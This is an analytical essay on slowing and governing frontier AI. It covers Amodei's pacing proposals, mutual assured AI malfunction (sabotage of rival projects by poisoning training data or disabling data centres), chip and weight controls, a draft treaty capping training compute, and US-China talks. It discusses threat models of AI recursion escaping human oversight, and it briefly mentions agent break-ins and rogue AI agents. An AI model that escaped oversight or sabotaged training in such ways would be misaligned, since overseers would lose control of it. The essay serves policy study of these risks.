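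A good example would not sway a terrorist group. Amodei says well-built AI will be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, but his proposals are rules for developers. They would affect a rogue group indirectly, because slower progress by leading developers would leave it less to steal or copy.

### Trump and the other replies

Others in the industry had already asked for something similar. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Altman promised within hours of Amodei's essay to admit independent evaluators as well, and that Elon Musk replied to the essay, "Dario is right."

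The Trump administration was much less receptive. According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent had said four days before the essay appeared that the United States could not pause because China would not. President Trump first blamed the warnings on "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that on September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed with him that there was too much alarm. Altman, by contrast, said no amount of competitive pressure on America could justify recklessness.

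The government later moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. In his November essay, he notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Some critics accepted that AI should slow down but did not want Amodei to decide how. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, a power that evaluators invited in by a company lack. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Landemore (2026),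 in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments.

Others thought the slowdown was far too small. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only sensible thing is to stop.

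Häggström supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its dangerous end. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

### How much lead there is to spend

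If American companies run at half speed for a year, they lose six months to a rival that does not slow down. To delay by a full year and stay ahead, they need a lead of more than a year, which they may not have. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic said that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the democracies had a substantial lead in compute, but that Chinese laboratories' models were not far behind in intelligence. A six-month lead would cover half of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for.

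Amodei can reply that the lead isn't fixed. Stricter export controls could slow China down, and he supports bills to impose them. China might also agree to slow down, in which case neither side would lose ground. But without an agreement or a longer lead, his limit on slowing down conflicts with the time he says alignment needs.

Bauschard also questions what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and an advantage in cyberattack may disappear with the next model release. A lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Such a lead could also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage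 became permanent.

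## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

If Beijing might attack rather than accept a permanent American lead, racing is dangerous even for the side that is winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that danger will deter governments from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to superintelligence, and that a government expecting sabotage has much less reason to try to build it. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each knows the other would retaliate. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for the public in TIME, they expect MAIM to become the default.

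### Why a rival's project is a threat either way

Suppose a government sees a rival building a superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may soon have missile defences and cyberweapons that neutralise the government's nuclear deterrent. If the rival loses control, the system endangers everyone. Both outcomes threaten the government's survival, and a promise of peaceful use would do little to reassure it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

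They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself instead of assisting people as it does today. A recursion could make a lead of months overwhelming, and it is also when people would have the least oversight of what the AI was designing.

Interference with a rival's project would begin with espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with the training data or the model, so that the finished system performs poorly and its makers don't know why. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable the data centres' cooling equipment or the power plants that supply them. Bombing the data centres themselves would be a last resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably be unnecessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the supply chains for AI chips.

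States can already carry out much of this sabotage. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a developer that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but neither of those Gulf states has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether China would bomb data centres in Virginia.

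It is less clear that the threat already deters anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking this way. He reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

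Hendrycks and colleagues want states to manage the standoff as it develops by explaining which activities would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities so that an attack need not kill many civilians, allowing inspections, and not fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals panic. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a route to a treaty. They argue that wary rivals will not agree to halt unless somebody can catch and stop cheats, and that the ability to sabotage could enforce the agreement until inspections are good enough.

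### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Besides MAIM, the strategy includes nonproliferation, which is aimed at terrorists, and competitiveness. Competitiveness includes making more chips and military drones at home, so that a war over Taiwan would not cripple a country's economy and armed forces.

Deterrence and nonproliferation partly conflict, because deterrence works best if rivals can spy on each other's laboratories and damage them, but nonproliferation requires them to be secure. Both are possible if security is good enough to keep out a gang but not a major intelligence agency. However, after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, it seems likely that a gang with good AI will soon be able to do what once took an agency.

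Theft poses a similar problem. In a comment under *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's weights is arguably sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. But the theft also creates a second copy for terrorists to steal.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make MAD work: there is a clear red line, everybody can see an attack coming, the victim knows who launched it, the victim's weapons survive the attack, its retaliation gets through, nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They think MAIM clearly fails four of these conditions (the red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding) and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not have to work in the same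 way as MAD. That is fair, but MAIM still needs some way to deter rivals.

MAD threatens a country's cities, whereas MAIM threatens its AI project. This may be too little. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr objected in an earlier RAND commentary that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that winning the race is worth V, that sabotage succeeds with probability p, and that a sabotaged state suffers an extra loss C beyond the project itself. Compared with halting, trying is worth

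(1 − p)V − pC.

If C is zero, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Even if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, C must exceed a ninth of V to deter the attempt. If sabotage succeeds half the time, C must exceed V. C includes the wasted money and the risk of a wider war, but a government that expects to dominate the world may put V very high.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state goes ahead. If rivals threaten to attack a recursion in particular, the state has a reason to choose slower and safer methods. It also has to divert money from research to protection. If it ignores a series of warnings, its rivals learn that it is determined.

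Detecting a dangerous AI project is much harder than detecting a missile launch. Progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack, and Wildeford and Delaney think a state might hide its data centres or spread training across many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is about this difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help, as a red line, since it would plainly justify interference. They add that red lines can be somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

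Events in 2026 suggest this red line would be hard to apply. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much research there had sped up, and Anthropic was still using a mixture of human and AI labour. A foreign spy would have much worse information for judging when the remaining humans had stopped mattering to the research. There might not be much time either. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a recursion could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

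Sabotage is also less reliable than a nuclear strike, because a state can repair a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, the most believable threats are of attacks that would only cause delay. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are open to carefully designed deterrence as an alternative to racing. But they think that if projects become able to withstand cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

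The most troubling difference may be timing. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, and because each side's submarines and missiles can survive a first strike, its leaders can wait until they are sure one has happened. A state that waits to be sure about a superintelligence may be too late, so it has to act on suspicion. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of MAD, and the RAND commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

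For instance, if each of two governments had a 2% chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other had crossed the line, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 11% over three years and 33% over ten. The length of time matters because Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

Defenders of MAIM also argue that the danger comes from the race rather than from MAIM. Governments that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider attacking it even without a written doctrine, and they would make more mistakes with less communication. This is a good reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a world free of such fears. But a government that prepares attacks and tells its officials to look for reasons to launch them may create new suspicions. For MAIM to reduce the danger, better communication has to prevent more false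 alarms than those preparations cause. The new hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents might help prevent some.

### Whether a government would carry out the threat

A threat of sabotage can fail because the other side would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Suppose Chinese leaders believe that attacking American data centres has a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and they consider American domination half as bad as nuclear war. The attack then makes sense only if they think the project has more than a 40% chance of leading to domination, since 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. Few governments would be that confident about a technology that nobody has built.

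*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash 2025), reaches a similar conclusion from three scenarios. It finds that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. MAIM assumes nearly the opposite, that the states falling behind will restrain the leader. If the paper is right, a country in second place runs a greater risk of attack by catching up than the leader does by pulling ahead.

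Leaders' beliefs about AI strongly affect how likely they are to attack. The newsletter Import AI quotes the RAND study as finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the first mover's advantage to last. In an exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought human-level AI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The belief that AI will give the first mover a major advantage therefore makes threats of sabotage credible, but it also makes an unnecessary war more likely.

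In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. Policymakers who lack experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. But Rendall et al. note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat may therefore be weak for years and then suddenly become serious, leaving little time to agree on rules.

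Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's progress, disperse and harden its data centres, and prepare its society for attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance gives its owner total power. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour resilience over the ability to disrupt a rival.

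A project hardened against sabotage is also harder for outsiders to stop if it gets out of control. But resilience protects a country from people it cannot deter or even identify. Before the Hugging Face break-in, Mazarr expected the near-term dangers to be attacks by individuals or small groups and cases of AI spontaneously causing harm. That has turned out to describe 2026 better than a great-power struggle over one decisive machine does.

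### Which rogue actors it could stop

Deterrence is most likely to work against a hostile state with visible data centres. Such a state's leaders usually want to survive, and their chips are expensive, hard to replace and easy to find. If the state is small and has neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful protector, a great power can threaten it without much fear of retaliation, so deterrence need not be mutual. The threat is the main restraint in this case, though spies and satellites have to find the targets.

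Yudkowsky proposed a similar threat in 2023 as part of an international moratorium. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes him as saying that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." The threat is weaker if a state has stolen a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A thousand chips would draw only about 1.5 megawatts, which could pass for the power use of an ordinary factory.

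When a government tolerates a company's project, a foreign threat influences the company mainly through that government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how the threat of sabotage might lead countries to police themselves. For example, a Chinese warning might persuade Washington to stop an American company from starting a recursion. The warning would fail if Washington thought China was bluffing or did not know what the company was doing. The company might expect the American armed forces to protect its data centres. A reckless company also doesn't believe its project will end in disaster, so a warning about the danger may not persuade it.

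Detection is therefore more important than the threat in this case. The company's own staff and any evaluators or inspectors inside the building are best placed to provide it, because they can see more than a foreign spy can. Their government can then stop the project with a court order. But a government that knows about the danger and still tolerates it would first have to change its mind, and foreign pressure could help with that.

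If a group hides its project on rented or scattered compute, other governments have no target to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can tell who carried it out. But the saboteur still has to know where the project is. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, participants playing senior American officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need. If an attack is hard to trace after it has happened, a project that has not yet attacked anyone will be harder to trace.

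Stopping such a group depends almost entirely on finding it. Once the authorities find it, they can arrest its members and have the cloud companies switch off its servers, without threatening anybody. Threats could be useful earlier, against companies that rent out chips without checking their customers and against governments that shelter the group. If a group used 20 suppliers, and each independently had a 5% chance of noticing something suspicious in a given month, the chance that at least one would notice that month would be 64%. A group that ran a published model on its own hardware would avoid all of these suppliers, so the only sure protection would have been to keep a dangerous model from reaching it.

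Threats of punishment are useless against members of a group who welcome death. They may still care about failing, but a high chance of failure does not necessarily make them give up. When Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons did not work, the cult used sarin. Sabotage would still work on such a group's servers once somebody had found them, but it would deny the group its AI rather than deter it from trying. Preventing the group from getting chips and model weights is more dependable. Threats might still deter its suppliers, donors and less committed members, who may want to live.

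MAIM could even give such a group a new opportunity. Some of the people Torres describes might want to start an apocalyptic war. To do that without a superintelligence, they would need only to convincingly fake a Chinese attack on an American data centre when Washington already expected one. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could copy another country's coding style and methods of attack. Sabotage may deter a developer even if nobody knows who carried it out, but a government needs to know who attacked it before it retaliates.

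## The case for denying access and banning superintelligence

Supporters of denial try to control what people need to build or run a superintelligence, because threats restrain only those who fear them, while everyone needs chips. Moderate supporters would keep advanced chips, unpublished weights and dangerous models from particular countries and customers, but let the leading companies continue. Stricter supporters would stop everyone, because those restrictions would not stop a careless company that already has its own data centres.

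### Chips and customers

The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that overseas data centres serving companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Sales of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face new licence requirements, because the department thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on.

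According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides companies from the listed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could perform nearly 10^25 operations in a year, about twice what the final training run of gpt-oss-120b took. That is too little to reach the frontier. But the rule is aimed at China's AI companies, not at terrorists, and a data centre that rented chips to a Japanese cult like Aum Shinrikyo would not need a licence under this part of the rule.

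Enforcement has been slow even against China. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

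People also disagree about whether denial keeps the United States ahead. An essay on Lawfare, a site about national security law, calls the belief that it does a fallacy. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, because it is building its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. This dispute matters less for rogue groups, since no cult can build a chip industry. But if China eventually exports its own advanced chips, American controls will no longer be enough to keep such chips from rogue groups.

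### Weights before and after publication

A developer that keeps its weights private has to guard them, and their size makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the servers holding it could send out only a gigabyte an hour, a hacker would need about six weeks to copy it, and the developer would have that long to notice. The limit would not stop an employee who walked out with a hard drive, so the developer also has to restrict who has physical access to the machines.

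A government can also restrict who uses a closed model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The order kept the models from foreign criminals and from any American using them to find security flaws.

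Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off access. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on chips can limit how many copies a group runs and how much retraining it can do, unless the model is small enough for a gaming computer. Controls on access to closed models might also slow the next open release by making it harder for open developers to copy from those models' answers.

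Intervention is most effective before model weights are published, but American export law barely covers that stage. A January 2025 rule covered some closed weights but exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the export category for model weights. A law requiring a licence to publish weights might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build constitutional protections into any licensing system either way.

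An article on Just Security, a national security site, objects that export controls on open models would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. This is a good objection to export controls, because a domestic terrorist could get a model without anyone exporting it. It is weaker against a rule that forbids publishing a particular dangerous model to anyone.

American rules would not bind Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, and some observers concluded that China would keep publishing models whatever the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was the need for security and control, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness.

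### A halt for everybody

Partly because none of these measures restrains a reckless company with its own chips, some people want to prohibit superintelligence altogether.

The best-known appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. According to the institute, almost 65,000 people signed within days, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which only 5% of respondents supported fast,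 unregulated development. ControlAI also wants a ban.

The statement makes a demand but does not include a plan for meeting it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to turn the idea into a legal text. The most detailed version is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which provides a draft treaty with a commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop specialised AI, such as software for self-driving cars. The restrictions would end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and governments had strong controls on misuse.

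### What the draft treaty would require

The draft would make it illegal to use more than 10^24 operations in a training run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards, since even DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a cap that is too high could be disastrous.

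To enforce the limits, the coalition would track the specialised chips used for AI. Anyone could keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, but larger collections would have to be in monitored facilities. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

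Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist. Governments would start with sales records and mandatory reports from owners, then look for missing chips through intelligence work, power consumption data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's total.

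At the monitored sites, inspectors would have physical access to the chips and check whether each was running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do some of this checking. They do not think such devices could replace the search for chips, because an owner whose chips nobody has located could decline to install them.

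A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could face economic sanctions and visa bans. If it tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could disrupt the project by other means. Abecassis describes the members as a defensive military coalition, like former enemies who unite against an urgent common threat. Disrupting a project this way is much like sabotage under MAIM, but governments would have agreed in advance on what to forbid, and could rely on inspectors' reports and not only on spies' suspicions.

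A member could also leave the coalition and expel inspectors from data centres holding 100,000 chips. At the same speed, those chips would perform 10^27 operations in nine and a half months, and a million chips would do so in about one month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping existing chips leaves other countries little time to react. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose much of the AI they use now.

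### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap counts operations, but what matters is the ability of the finished model, and better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose that a dangerous ability now takes a training run of 10^27 operations, twice the estimate for Grok 4, and that the requirement falls threefold every year. After t years the run takes 10^27 / 3^t operations:

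| Years from now | Operations needed | Multiple of the 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 110 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.46 |

The run falls below the cap after about 6.3 years. It would still need approval then, but after 7.7 years the 16 chips that anyone may keep without monitoring could complete it in a year.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. It is an average over years when people did nearly all the research, so the current rate may well be higher. Epoch's figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 also suggest a faster rate, though one pair of models is weak evidence. If AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, each year now brings two years' worth, and the requirement falls ninefold a year. The dangerous run would then fall below the cap in just over three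 years.

Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery like that would use up nearly two years of the margin at once, perhaps without warning.

The coalition could tighten the limits every year to keep pace with better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the allowance of 16 chips would shrink to less than one within three years, and the authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. They would instead restrict research that improves algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions slowed improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the same margin would last 38 years.

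A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because people can do research in their heads. Scher and colleagues have some hope of verifying a research ban, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden work.

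The plan's interviews with human researchers are of limited use if AI does much of the research, as it now does at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and wanted a halt before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI development. After that, a treaty would have to control how people use trained models as well as how they train new ones, which would take more intrusive inspections. In July 2026, they still believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately (Scher et al., 2026). Given METR's findings about Anthropic, a treaty signed now would probably need tighter supervision of existing models than the draft describes.

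Delay would also put more chips in circulation, and governments might build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues thought unlikely to exist on a large scale in 2025. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI advises against taking smaller steps first. But the longer paper by Scher and colleagues includes a staged version of the agreement that begins with confidence-building measures, because no government is yet willing to accept the full agreement.

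### Whether only outlaws would have AI

People often object to weapons bans by saying that criminals will ignore them. The equivalent objection to a ban on superintelligence is that only careful builders would stop.

The objection that rogue actors would ignore a ban is weak for small groups, because they depend on models that large companies produce. If those companies stopped developing new models, small groups would have no new ones to take. They could keep using existing open models, but everyone else would have access to the same ones.

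A government with a hidden data centre is a more serious problem. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret project. A project that needs five years has a 17% chance of finishing undetected. If better algorithms shorten the work to two years, the chance rises to 49%. The halt's effectiveness therefore depends on how well it controls research, because leaked or secret discoveries make cheating faster and cheaper. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against that of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

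The objection applies more strongly to partial denial. If the leading companies keep developing AI while governments police everyone else, each advance gives rogue actors something better to steal, and cheaper methods let them afford to build it themselves.

### The defenders' tools

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and should abandon export controls because they don't work and have serious drawbacks. The June order to Anthropic supports part of this case because it was aimed at foreigners but took two of the best models away from everyone.

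A general halt would harm defenders less than it sounds, because they could keep the models they have and build specialised tools, for example to find software flaws or detect a new virus. They would lose the stronger general models they might otherwise have had, but so would attackers. This would favour defenders if stronger AI helps attackers more than it helps them. Scher and colleagues think stronger AI would sometimes help attackers, and give biological weapons as a possible example. They also expect a dangerous period in computer security, when AI can carry out attacks but has not yet helped to harden every important system.

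A halt would also leave current threats in place. A terrorist with a published model could go on using it, and defenders would have to develop better defences against it without a more capable general AI. If today's open models turned out to be dangerous enough to help someone cause a pandemic, a halt could lead to more deaths.

### Who would hold the controls

The draft treaty would put two governments, one of them a dictatorship, in charge of a system that tracks chips and monitors training and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but expect far worse without a treaty. If a private company aligned a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. To limit government abuse, Scher and colleagues propose to define inspectors' powers narrowly, make inspectors' work transparent and require several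 countries to share control. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of some nuclear research.

The comparison with a few people ruling through superintelligence is fair if that outcome is likely. But Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence built with current methods would probably obey nobody, so their main reason for accepting the risk of tyranny has to be the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and expects several companies to reach superintelligence at about the same time could reasonably fear the inspectors more.

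The burden would at least fall mostly on a small number of people. Under the draft, anyone can own 16 H100s, far more than a household or most small businesses would want. But the burden will stay this limited only while algorithms improve slowly. If the limit fell to a single chip, the treaty would need surveillance closer to what Bostrom imagined for easy nukes.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

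Neither superpower can achieve a halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Writing in 2025, Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. By the autumn of 2026, the two countries had got as far as holding talks.

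Xi visited Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical on this subject. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but that is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

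The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

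Such an agreement might prevent an accidental war, and the incident channel might help if an AI escaped from a laboratory in either country. But the announcements included no limit on training, no inspections and no rule about publishing weights. Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access to chips on the day Trump left for Asia. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the unresolved issues.

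## Whether defensive AI can stop an attacking one

Bessent's answer to dangerous Chinese models is that American laboratories should keep their lead, but this works only if a better AI can stop a worse one. Altman hopes that many good AIs would contain a few bad ones, which also requires defence to be practical.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. If it takes $10 million to cancel a $1 million attack, the balance is 10 to 1 in the attacker's favour. Political scientists developed the idea to study invasions. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* inverts the ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces, so a high number favours the defender.

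A single ratio can mislead, because it may change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, therefore start from a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. For a chosen level of success S\*, the balance is then

R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S\*).

A larger R means an easier attack. The balance between attack and defense can change even when both sides double their budgets. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, but twice the money would pay for the other half. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited that gap in 1940.

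Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in many conflicts extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, each side finds flaws at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. As long as neither side has found them all, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero-days. With 100 flaws, the results are:

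| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days for an equal attacker | Zero-days for an attacker with a tenth of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
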